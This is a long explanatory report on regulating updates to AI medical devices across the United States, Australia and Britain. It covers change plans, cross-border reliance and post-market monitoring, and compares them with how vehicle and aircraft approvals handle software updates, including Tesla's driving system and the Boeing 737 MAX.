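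Suppose the X-ray maker's American plan is broader than the one described earlier and covers four changes. The British column in this table is invented because the draft regulations leave the judgement to an approved body. The Australian column applies the draft guidance.

| Change in the plan | United States | Australia | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining on newer X-rays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
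| New makes of X-ray machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alert threshold anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for single hospitals | Yes | Yes, if the maker stays responsible | No |

Australia would probably reject the moving threshold because the TGA excludes changes to safety-critical features, including alarm and alert behaviour. Adding new X-ray machines should be acceptable, as one of the TGA's examples is a chest X-ray program that will support two more machine models after three years. Fine-tuning is possible in Australia, but the imagined British assessor does not allow local changes.

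If the maker wants to sell one version everywhere, it can make only the changes that appear in all three lists:

{retraining, machines, threshold, fine-tuning} ∩ {retraining, machines, fine-tuning} ∩ {retraining, machines, threshold} = {retraining, machines}

Each new country can remove changes from this common set but cannot add any. The X-ray maker can tolerate the loss because retraining is the change it makes most often. A company whose product works well only after each hospital tunes it would lose most of the benefit of its plan.

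The TGA's exclusion of alert behaviour needs clearer wording before anyone can apply it to triage software. Retraining changes which X-rays set off an alert, even if the threshold stays at 0.5. Read literally, the exclusion would rule out the retraining that the TGA lists first among suitable changes. The agency presumably means to exclude changes to the rules for raising an alert, not every change in the underlying scores.

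Countries can also agree on a change but set different pass marks. In the earlier example, version 2 met the American limit of 2 points because its confidence interval reached a loss of only 1.7. If the British assessor had set the limit at 1.5 points, version 2 would have failed in Britain, and a maker with a single worldwide version would have had to hold it back everywhere. On the same test set, a version exactly as good as version 1 would meet a 1.5-point limit only about half the time. One strict country can therefore delay updates in all the others, unless the maker buys a larger test set.

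Alternatively, the maker could keep several versions. It could ship each quarterly release with a threshold of 0.4 in Boston and Leeds and 0.5 in Sydney, and fine-tune separate copies for hospitals in the United States and Australia. That would mean eight general builds a year, two per release, plus the local copies. Each build needs its own test, because changing the threshold changes the rates of missed cases and false alarms. If a hospital in Leeds then reports several missed cases, the maker has to work out whether Sydney's build has the same fault. Regulators would also find it harder to learn from one another's experience, because they would be comparing different products with the same name.

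### Counting the submissions

The value of recognising a plan depends on how many submissions it saves. Suppose the X-ray maker releases a retrained version every quarter in all three countries and revises its plan every two years, which adds half a submission a year in each country that has accepted the plan. The first figures in the table are based on the assumption that every retraining would need a submission in every country. The last column is based on the more realistic assumption that retraining never needs an application in Australia.

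| Arrangement | Submissions a year, if retraining needs one everywhere | If it needs none in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 12 | 8 |
| Plan approved by the FDA only | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| American plan recognised by Australia and Britain | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Separate plan approved in each country | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An American change plan alone saves the maker 3.5 submissions a year, and recognition abroad saves up to seven more. A maker that sells in ten countries would save even more, because each country without a plan can add as many as four submissions.

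The last two rows are the same because a separate plan in each country would also let updates through without a filing. Recognition therefore saves little paperwork compared with separate plans. It mainly reduces review work, since one regulator examines the plan in full, a British body makes a shorter check and the TGA usually makes none. It should also leave the maker with one plan to follow, whereas three regulators working separately might each impose different test sets and floors.

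Each submission also takes time to review, which a yearly count leaves out. If a British review of each version took six months, Leeds would always run at least two releases behind Boston, receiving version 2 when the maker had already released version 4. The maker might then bundle its updates and send Britain one a year, which would cut the British workload to a quarter but leave patients with an older model for longer.

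### Recognising a single version

These differences raise the more basic question of what a foreign regulator should recognise. The most cautious option is to recognise a single version of the software. The regulator then knows exactly what it accepted, and can use a fingerprint of the file to check whether a hospital is running that version. Someone outside the company has also examined the evidence for that version. This is the right choice for software whose mistakes nobody else would catch, such as a program that clears X-rays without a radiologist's review.

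Waiting for several regulators to approve a change delays updates, and an unchanged model can perform worse as scanners and diseases change. A rule meant to protect patients may therefore leave them with a worse program. The effect would be greatest in small countries, where a maker that has to file four times a year to serve a few dozen hospitals may stop updating its program or stop selling it.

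### Recognising the plan

A country that recognises the plan can judge in advance the changes likely to arrive over several years. Its officials can read which data the maker may use, which patient groups have their own minimum performance level and what happens if a version fails. They do not need to repeat this review each quarter.

Relying on another regulator's approval can spread its mistakes. Suppose the American plan sets no minimum performance for patients with pacemakers, and each reviewer has an even chance of noticing the omission. If the FDA, the TGA and a British body reviewed the plan independently, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the other two simply accepted the FDA's judgement, the chance would be 50%, and if the FDA missed the omission, the weak test would govern updates in all three countries. Real reviewers share training and guidance,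 so their mistakes probably overlap and separate reviews would help less. Even so, the example is a reason to prefer the British model of a short second review to accepting the plan without reading it.

Even the FDA has used change plans for only a few years, so a foreign regulator that relies on one now cannot yet check whether plans with strict floors have led to better updates than plans with loose ones.

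### Recognising the maker's competence

A regulator could go further and recognise the company itself. If it trusted a maker to develop, test and monitor its software well, it would not need a list of planned changes. The maker could respond to a disease that nobody foresaw, or switch to an underlying model that did not exist when it first applied, both of which are hard to cover in a plan. One appraisal could also cover every product the company sells, and several regulators could share it, as they already share audits of quality systems.

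The FDA tried this idea in its Software Precertification pilot. In September 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. It proposed to appraise each company against five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. A company that passed could have marketed some lower-risk software without premarket review, and riskier software after a shorter review. In return, the company would have shared data on how its products performed in use.

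The agency ended the pilot in September 2022 without adopting the scheme. It concluded that it could not fully implement the approach without new legislation. The pilot had included only volunteers and a small range of products. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency a narrower authority, over change plans.

The pilot therefore did not show whether companies that score well on such an appraisal release safer updates, which is what would matter most to a foreign regulator. It failed for legal and practical reasons, and it does not show that competence is a bad guide to quality. But the principles were hard to measure. Two assessors may disagree about whether a company has a proactive culture, whereas an assessor can check whether version 5 finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs. Large firms with compliance departments would also find it easier to look competent than a small firm with a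 better model.

Accepting a company's competence across borders would add to these difficulties. A maker with excellent procedures can still know nothing about Australian hospitals. Its competence can also change when its best engineers leave or another firm buys it, and a foreign regulator might learn of that only at the next audit. Competence works better as a condition for relying on a plan, because under a plan the maker runs the tests and judges its own results.

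A recognised plan would be considerably safer if the maker also sent each relying regulator the results for every release. The notice would need the version number, the results against each floor, any failed tests and the total change since the baseline, which are almost exactly the documents that the TGA may request under its draft. The X-ray maker already has to produce most of them, so sending them to three countries four times a year would add little work. The regulators would not need to approve anything, and might read only the results for releases that came close to a limit. If a hospital reported that version 5 had missed a collapsed lung, an official in Sydney would already have that version's results on file.

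## Monitoring updated products and withdrawing recognition

Even if the X-ray maker sent every relying regulator its test results for each release, those results would cover only the maker's own test images, so a regulator in Sydney would still not know how well the new version works on Sydney's patients.

| What a relying regulator needs to know | Where it can find out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
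| Which version each hospital is running | Version numbers, unique device identifiers, the maker's own records | Several versions can share one identifier |
| What changed | The maker's notice of change | The maker may send it only to hospitals, or leave out what matters locally |
| How the version performs locally | Logs compared with doctors' findings, incident reports | Nobody makes the comparison |
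| What the reference regulator has learned | Published recalls, confidential reports between regulators | The problem may be too small or too slow to prompt a report |

### Tracing versions and incidents

A unique device identifier is a code that a maker assigns to a device and records in a regulator's database. One part, the model code, identifies the model, and the other identifies the production run. For software, European device law puts the version number in the second part. The maker must assign a new model code if a change, such as a modified algorithm, alters the software's performance, safety or intended use. A security patch doesn't require one. American rules require a new model code for a new "version or model", but let the maker set the limits within which its products count as the same version or model. A retrained X-ray program could therefore get a new model code in Europe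 and keep its old one in the United States.

The maker usually has better records than the database. Unlike a maker of hip implants, it delivers its program online and can see which build each hospital has installed. A regulator would normally have to ask the maker for that list.

Hospitals can change a tool's settings, so the version number alone does not establish what a hospital was running. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for hospital reviews of AI failures, calls for investigators to establish the version and local configuration active at the time, how staff actually used the tool, and whether the hospital can correct the fault itself or depends on the vendor. Investigators also need the logs of outputs and user actions. The framework treats a hospital's inability to reconstruct an event as a possible weakness in its own right. For the X-ray program, a useful log would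 record the image, the version, the threshold, the score and when a radiologist opened the image.

Incident reports add information missing from the logs. American device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. They must also report events abroad if they sell a similar device in the United States, so the FDA may learn of a failure in Sydney.

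This system works better for a pump that stops than for a model that gets slightly worse. A program that finds 94% of collapsed lungs misses six in 100 even when it works as specified. One missed case is therefore not clearly a malfunction, and a fault may show up only in a count of many cases.

Regulators also exchange confidential reports through a scheme run by IMDRF. It is meant for serious problems that could affect other countries, so a drop of a few points in sensitivity at four hospitals might never be reported through it.

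### One bad update, from release to correction

Suppose version 5 of the X-ray program meets every minimum in its change plan. It also does well in a two-week trial at three American hospitals, and the maker sends it to all customers. Some of the new training images came from portable machines that sharpen their pictures automatically. Four Sydney hospitals use the same machines with that feature turned off, and the program's detection rate there drops from 94% to 80%.

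Nine days later, a radiologist in Sydney finds a collapsed lung in an image that has waited four hours in the ordinary queue, and reports it to the hospital. Version 4 also missed cases, so the hospital cannot tell from this one case whether anything is wrong.

The hospitals are more likely to detect the fault if they pool their counts of missed cases. Suppose each hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a month and investigates if the program misses three or more. Each hospital then has a 32% chance of catching the fault in the first month. If the four hospitals pool their counts and investigate at six misses, the chance rises to 84%. With version 4, either rule would raise a false alarm in only 2% or 3% of months. Counting misses takes little work for this product because a radiologist reads every image and the hospital can compare those reports with the alerts. Hospitals could not make this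 comparison for software that cleared images without a radiologist.

The hospitals send their logs to the maker's Australian sponsor. The maker runs the missed images through both versions, sees that version 4 would have flagged most of them, and reinstates it in Sydney within a day. It can do so quickly because the plan required it to keep the preceding version ready. The hospitals could have switched off the program themselves, but they normally could not have installed version 4. The maker also has to check whether version 5 contained security fixes, since a rollback could remove them.

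If the maker refused, the TGA could require a recall, which for software can mean a correction sent over the internet. It could also suspend or cancel the register entry. But that entry covers a kind of device, not a single version, so suspending it would also stop the supply of version 4. A recall of version 5 alone would fit the problem better.

The American clearance does not change. The FDA cleared version 1 and the plan, the maker complied with both, and hospitals in Boston may be doing well with version 5. The agency could inspect the maker or press it to file a revised plan, but withdrawing the clearance would be harder. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not undo a 510(k) clearance simply by reconsidering it, and should have used the statutory procedure for reclassifying a device. A clearance can therefore remain in force after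 the FDA begins to doubt it, so a foreign regulator that waits for the FDA to withdraw it may wait too long.

Nothing would happen automatically in other countries either. If Britain's planned reliance route were open and machines in Leeds were running version 5, the British certificate would remain valid until a British body acted. The maker would have to check whether any of those machines had the same setting.

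The TGA still has to decide what to do about version 6. It has no reason to reject the program, since version 4 works. But the failure shows that the plan's test set did not represent Sydney's hospitals, so the agency could keep accepting the program and stop accepting updates under the plan until the maker adds Australian images. Meanwhile, Boston would run version 5 and Sydney version 4, so the "preceding version" that the plan uses for comparison would differ between the two cities.

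### Legal powers to correct or withdraw

The powers differ mostly in how much they remove from the market and in how many countries.

| Power | Who holds it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or rollback | The maker | Any version, in any country |
| Recall order | The FDA | Devices in the United States that would probably cause serious harm or death |
| Suspension or cancellation of an entry | The TGA | Australian supply of every version under the entry |
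| Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of a certificate | The notified body that issued it | Sales throughout the EU |
| Safeguard measure | A national authority in the EU | Its own market at first, then possibly the whole EU |

The last of these powers comes closest to a shared withdrawal. Under EU device law, an authority that finds an unacceptable risk tells the maker to correct it. If the maker does not, the authority restricts or bans the device at home and notifies the other states and the Commission. If none of them objects within two months, all states must take corresponding measures, so a justified ban in one state can extend across the EU. Reliance has no equivalent mechanism. Australia and Britain may both accept a device because of the same FDA decision, but neither has to follow the other's recall or explain why it did not.

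European law partly makes up for this. A maker that corrects a device outside the EU must report the correction if it also sells the device in the EU, unless the cause is confined to the devices outside the EU. Other relying countries could adopt that rule with little effort. In the example, a similar rule in Britain would have required the maker to alert British officials as soon as it rolled back version 5 in Sydney.

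A notified body can also attach conditions to a certificate, such as limiting the device to certain patients or requiring a follow-up study. Another condition could be local monitoring of each new version, which, unlike suspension, would let hospitals keep using the program.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, even if nothing has gone wrong. Organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if they see a risk. A provider that believes its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. These duties do not yet apply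 to medical devices. They make the provider responsible for most of the monitoring, but it can measure local performance only if hospitals share their findings.

### How well monitoring works now

In the example, a radiologist reported a missed case and four hospitals counted the rest. Public records suggest that this seldom happens. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in the FDA's incident database from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. The comparable share for devices without AI was about 85%. Most of the reports on AI devices came from a blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes, neither of which resembles an X-ray program.

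The makers of these two products may just report more diligently than others, and the database does not record how often anyone uses a device, so the high counts do not show that the products are worse. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% for devices in general. Without a place or date, an analyst cannot tell whether a fault is confined to one hospital or began with one release. The database classed two events as deaths, but according to the reports, the device was not responsible in either case.

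Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, typically about 15 months after authorisation. A company that retrained quarterly would have prepared five updates in 15 months.

Ren and colleagues also searched for warnings in the American database and in safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found none for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. The search matched the names of makers and devices, so it may have missed some warnings. A foreign regulator that relied on the same public sources would have had the same difficulty finding them.

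Devices with a reported clinical performance study had a recall rate of 2.6%, compared with 7.8% for those without one, but the difference was much less certain after adjusting for other characteristics. Devices that combine software with hardware also had a much higher recall rate than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%). However, recall rates depend on detection as well as on faults, and an overheating pump is easier to notice than a triage program that has become worse at reading portable X-rays.

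Updates may be more common than the earlier figure of 2% implied. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on how AI errors reach patients, cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had gone through software-version updates. The two figures measure different things, because a new version may fix a bug or support a new scanner without new training data. But nearly half of these products may no longer be the build that the FDA assessed. The same paper cites a review in which 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm, but cautions that such reports cannot show how often harm happens, because nobody knows the total number of uses.

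### When users cannot tell what an update changed

Hospital staff are the most likely to notice a bad update, but they may not understand what has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, discuss cases in which an expert user cannot explain why the current version gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input.

One argument is that people learn when to rely on a system by using it. A radiologist may have learned over a year that an X-ray program is unreliable on patients with chest drains, and may check those images early. After an update, the program may instead be unreliable on a different group, and the habit would no longer protect anyone. This problem comes from change over time, so it is separate from the familiar difficulty of explaining a single output.

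The test of version 2 described earlier shows that such a change can be large even when the average hardly moves. Version 2 missed two more collapsed lungs than version 1, but 30 of its misses were cases that version 1 had caught. A hospital that received only the two detection rates would think almost nothing had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe several causes. The maker may not have kept the records that would explain the difference, the records may be in technical files that clinicians never see, or a clinician may have the right document but no time to read it in an emergency. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them, but if they were told nothing, they would base their trust on an older system.

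One proposal is to measure the system on the requirements that matter for its use, such as accuracy and fairness, and to tell users when a change passes a set threshold. The information would vary by user, so the maker's engineers might see every shift while radiologists would hear only about those that should alter how they work. Its proponents say the AI Act helps to identify which changes matter legally, but many lawful changes that need no new assessment still affect how far a doctor should trust the output.

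Disclosing changes by threshold is sensible, but it works only if the threshold is applied to data from where the product is used. Version 5 met every limit on American images, so Sydney's radiologists would have learned nothing about the change unless someone had also measured the new version on Sydney's images. Showing radiologists a dozen images on which the old and new versions disagree might also help. This takes a few minutes and teaches them more about how the new version behaves than a percentage would.

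### The British commission and the cost of monitoring

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and proposed shifting much of the scrutiny of medical AI to after it enters use. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants regulators to monitor devices continuously throughout their working life. New models would first be used under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if they performed well, a staged approach the commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. The public would be able to search for safety information on particular devices, including incidents.

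*National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a summary by the health technology news site HTN, mentions recommendations for more regular performance reports and a process for makers to report degradation. The commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme (the British system for reporting problems with medicines and devices) and fines for makers that break the law. Contracts between makers and hospitals should state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not left responsible for all of them after installation.

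At their March meeting, the commissioners agreed to consider how to build monitoring into change plans, according to *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026). Built-in monitoring may be the most useful idea for countries that rely on foreign plans. If the X-ray plan had required the maker to compare alerts with radiologists' reports in every country, and to roll back any version that performed below a set minimum in any of them, it would have covered the failure in Sydney. The TGA would also have received Australian results under a plan that the FDA had approved.

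When the government accepted the recommendations in October, the MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on their classification next year, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The MHRA has also opened the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it tests regulatory methods with developers. This phase covers monitoring devices in use. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that a full timetable is due by spring 2027. The government's response commits it to a programme of work but does not yet give makers or hospitals any new duties.

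Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, objects that shifting oversight to the period when products are in use will benefit patients only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. A model can deteriorate for months without anyone noticing. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the commission's research, likewise said the real test was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

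The funding record gives some reason for doubt. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports that when an earlier review asked for a long-term funding commitment to the MHRA, the government accepted the recommendation only "in principle" and pointed to £1 million for the launch of AI Airlock. A pilot programme can develop ways to monitor devices, but it does not pay for a hospital to monitor twenty of them every month.

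Staged authorisation makes the objection more serious, because patients would be exposed to a new model when there was less evidence about it. A regulator that depends on application fees would also lose income as foreign plans reduced the number of applications, while needing more staff to monitor the products. An annual charge for each registered AI device would avoid that problem, and the regulator could set it higher for products that change often.

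Countries with small regulators, which gain the most from reliance, are often the least able to pay for monitoring. Such a country could still accept a foreign change plan if the maker had to supply local results and an outside laboratory checked a sample of them. Without these safeguards, it would do better to accept individual versions that someone has tested on its own patients, even though its hospitals would get improvements later.

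## How vehicles, aircraft and software security certificates handle updates

Even a country with few inspectors admits foreign cars and airliners, and its ministries buy security software tested by laboratories abroad. The makers keep changing these products after approval, so regulators in these fields have had to settle who judges an update and whether other countries accept that judgement.

### Type approval of vehicles

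In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a new car model needs type approval. An authority tests samples of the design, approves it, and relies on the maker to build every car to match it.

Under a 1958 agreement run by the United Nations in Geneva, governments write common technical regulations for parts such as brakes and headlamps. Each government chooses which regulations to apply. A government that applies the headlamp regulation must accept, without new tests, any headlamp that another participating government has approved under it. More than 50 countries take part, but the United States does not. According to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, American makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road.

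A vehicle's maker must report changes to the authority that approved the vehicle. If the vehicle still complies and needs no new tests, the authority revises its file. If it needs new tests, the authority extends the approval, and a large enough change means the vehicle counts as a new type. Other countries accept the outcome without reviewing the change. Because one authority keeps both the baseline and the history of changes, two countries cannot end up with different baselines, as they could for the X-ray program.

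This arrangement is weak because everyone depends on that one authority. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. About 8.5 million of the cars were in the EU, where approval by one state allowed them to be sold in all the others. A year later, Germany accused Fiat Chrysler of reducing emission controls after 22 minutes, when the official test took about 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed, and Germany could not withdraw Italy's approval.

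The EU rewrote its vehicle law in 2018. National authorities must now test cars already on sale, including those that another state approved, and the European Commission can order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Member states still recognize each other's approvals, but the authority that approved a car is no longer the only one that can check it for faults.

### Auditing the maker's update process

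UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers changes that vehicle makers make to software after sale. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

An authority first audits the maker's software update management system. It checks that the maker can identify which vehicles an update is for, work out whether it affects anything an approval covers, test it, protect it from tampering and keep records. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The authority also examines the vehicle, which must be able to return to the previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails.

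The regulation also provides an identification number for the software covered by each approval. The number for steering software, for example, refers to the UN regulation on steering. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. For each number, the maker must keep a register of the exact software versions before and after every update, with data that would reveal an altered file.

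This is more than most medical device regulators have. With a similar number, an official in Sydney could read the approved configuration of the X-ray program from the hospital's computer. But the number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If a maker retrained a model and decided that the approved characteristics were unaffected, the number would stay the same. The register would record the change, but a foreign official would have to ask for it.

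Like the single audit of device makers, this audit checks the maker's procedure for grading updates, not each decision taken under it.

### Rules for driving software

The UN has separate rules for systems that assist a driver and systems that replace one. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway by themselves at up to 130 km/h. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver stays responsible. By early 2026, negotiators had also drafted a regulation for fully automated driving. Manufacturers would have to provide a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), undergo an audit of their safety management, and report on how the system performs on the road.

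The rules on driver assistance are changing quickly. In April 2026 the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels road safety group, wrote in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* that Tesla's system appeared to go beyond even the next set of amendments to Regulation 171.

### Tesla's system and the Dutch approval

RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The system steers, changes lanes and overtakes. The driver can take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. According to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026), the approval followed 18 months of testing against more than 400 requirements.

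Some features of Tesla's system did not fit existing law. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), lists hands-free driving outside motorways and a speed setting that follows other traffic when the car is unsure of the limit. It adds that the rules assume separate functions, such as lane keeping and speed control, while Tesla's system works as a whole. An assessor cannot easily test one function of such a system on its own, and retraining might change all of them.

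EU law allows exemptions for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the current rules require. The approval is provisional and applies only in the country that granted it. It covers the whole EU only if the Commission authorises it after a committee vote by the member states. Until then, each state decides whether to recognise it (Electrek, 2026).

Lithuania was the first state to recognise the approval of Tesla FSD, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). In *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the German journalist Jakobi counted twelve states that had recognised it by 2 December, with Italy the latest.

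Countries examined Tesla's FSD to very different degrees. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* reports that Slovenia accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system. Denmark recognised the certificate on 10 June, and ETSC (2026) reports that the Danish motoring association had found a serious error in the system's behaviour in its own assessment.

Finland's review took seven months. Traficom went through the documents with Tesla and RDW, concentrating on Finnish conditions. It asked whether a driver with their hands off the wheel could regain control on a slippery road while the wheel was turning by itself. It also examined overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, where Tesla's manual warns that the system works less well, and how worn vehicles would behave, since Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular inspections. Only about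 6,500 Finnish cars could use the system, so the review was expensive per car, but RDW had less reason to study these conditions as closely.

Traficom did not repeat the whole assessment. It decided, for instance, that cars already on the road would not normally need an inspection when they downloaded the system. The update follows the international rules on vehicle software, so RDW had already assessed the updated car. Regulation 156 worked as intended in this respect.

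### An update to an approval that others had recognised

Several countries objected to a setting that let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the detected limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in early November RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum to 10% and return the setting to zero whenever the car starts. The product's name also changed to Tesla Assisted Driving, and RDW confirms that the new name will appear on the car's display and in the manual.

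The fullest account of how RDW assessed the update is a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or drives and would have no unexpected effects. The approval therefore remained valid without amendment, and RDW informed the nine other states that had recognised it by then. Owners in those countries were due to receive the change in a later download.

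These states had in effect accepted RDW's future judgements as well as its first one. They were at least told about the update, whereas Australia's draft guidance does not require notice of updates when a foreign regulator has approved the change plan.

This update was easy to assess, since a lower speed cap can hardly make a car more dangerous. A retrained driving model is harder to assess because it may handle most junctions better and a few worse. RDW reportedly tests whether a change has a negative effect. For a retrained model, it would have to compare performance in many kinds of situation, and the recognising countries would want to know which ones it had tried.

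The change was also partly a response to requests from other countries. According to the Chinese report, Germany had said it would vote for EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the speed margin to 10%. Its transport minister backed fast approval in October, when Tesla offered the new name (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Finland recognised the approval on 10 November, a week after RDW accepted the change (EconoTimes, 2026, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*). The stricter authorities set the terms for all the countries, as they do with a change plan that has to suit several countries.

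### The dispute over Tesla's evidence

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026), and RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

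RDW gave its reasons for approving Tesla's system in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff spent more than 3,000 hours on over 1,000 test runs, on tracks and public roads. They also reviewed Tesla's statistics and checked how the company gathered its European data, which compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas without it. But RDW says it cannot always give details, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison.

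American experience cannot fill the gap because, according to RDW, European and American cars run different software and the two versions of the system are not comparable. Accident figures from Texas are therefore for a different product, even though the two shared a name until this autumn.

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available and had no relevant incidents. This is limited evidence of safety. Even if the system had been on for the whole distance, the record would be statistically compatible with a true rate of one incident per 8 million kilometres. There is roughly one death per 200 million vehicle-kilometres on Dutch roads, so ordinary drivers would probably also have covered 24 million kilometres without a death. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and the reports should become more informative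 as the distance grows.

ETSC objects to the procedure as well as the evidence. Its June letter, *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), asked ministers not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered a set of safety questions. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that the committee's vote amounts to setting general policy behind closed doors. Traficom's account partly supports this, since the Commission must adapt the general rules if it authorises the exemption, and every maker could use the technology after about two years. A decision that affects every maker should require more public evidence than a decision about one maker's car.

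The committee has met twice without voting, and its next meeting moved from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reports that the Commission still wants technical changes first. If the committee rejects the proposal, the national approvals lapse after six months. Countries that relied separately on an FDA clearance have no shared rule like this for ending their reliance on it.

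### How aircraft authorities validate each other's certificates

The authority in an aircraft maker's home country issues the type certificate for a design. For Boeing this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under a US-EU agreement signed in 2008, each side builds on the other's work but normally issues its own certificate for a new aircraft, a step called validation.

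The two authorities agree in advance how much checking each product needs. Each accepts most of the other's minor changes without issuing anything. For many larger changes, it issues its own approval without a technical review. For new aircraft and the most important changes, its engineers study selected points, such as new technology or areas where American and European rules differ.

Aviation rules also classify design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics that matter for safe flight, and any other change is major. If the design changes so much that the authority would have to investigate nearly all of it again, the maker needs a new type certificate.

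For changes short of that, aviation has a *changed product rule*, which medical device law lacks, to determine which edition of the safety requirements applies. Normally a changed aircraft must meet the requirements in force when the maker applies for the change. The maker may use older requirements for parts that the change does not affect, for a change that is not significant, or where meeting the newest requirements would be impractical or would add little safety. A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

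### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. In March 2017, after several generations of the aircraft, it approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to that certificate, and EASA validated the decision.

The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when the nose pitched up steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The first design worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that some FAA flight test staff knew of the increase, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

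A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within four seconds. The final report of the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

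According to the same report, Boeing staff recorded in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training, so they would describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. That choice also mattered abroad, because a validating authority that concentrates on new features depends on the maker and the home authority to identify them.

The FAA also convened a Joint Authorities Technical Review with experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities. Its October 2019 report is the most useful for the problem of updates. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule dealt effectively with separate changes but not adequately with cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or pilots' responses. The documents that reached the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

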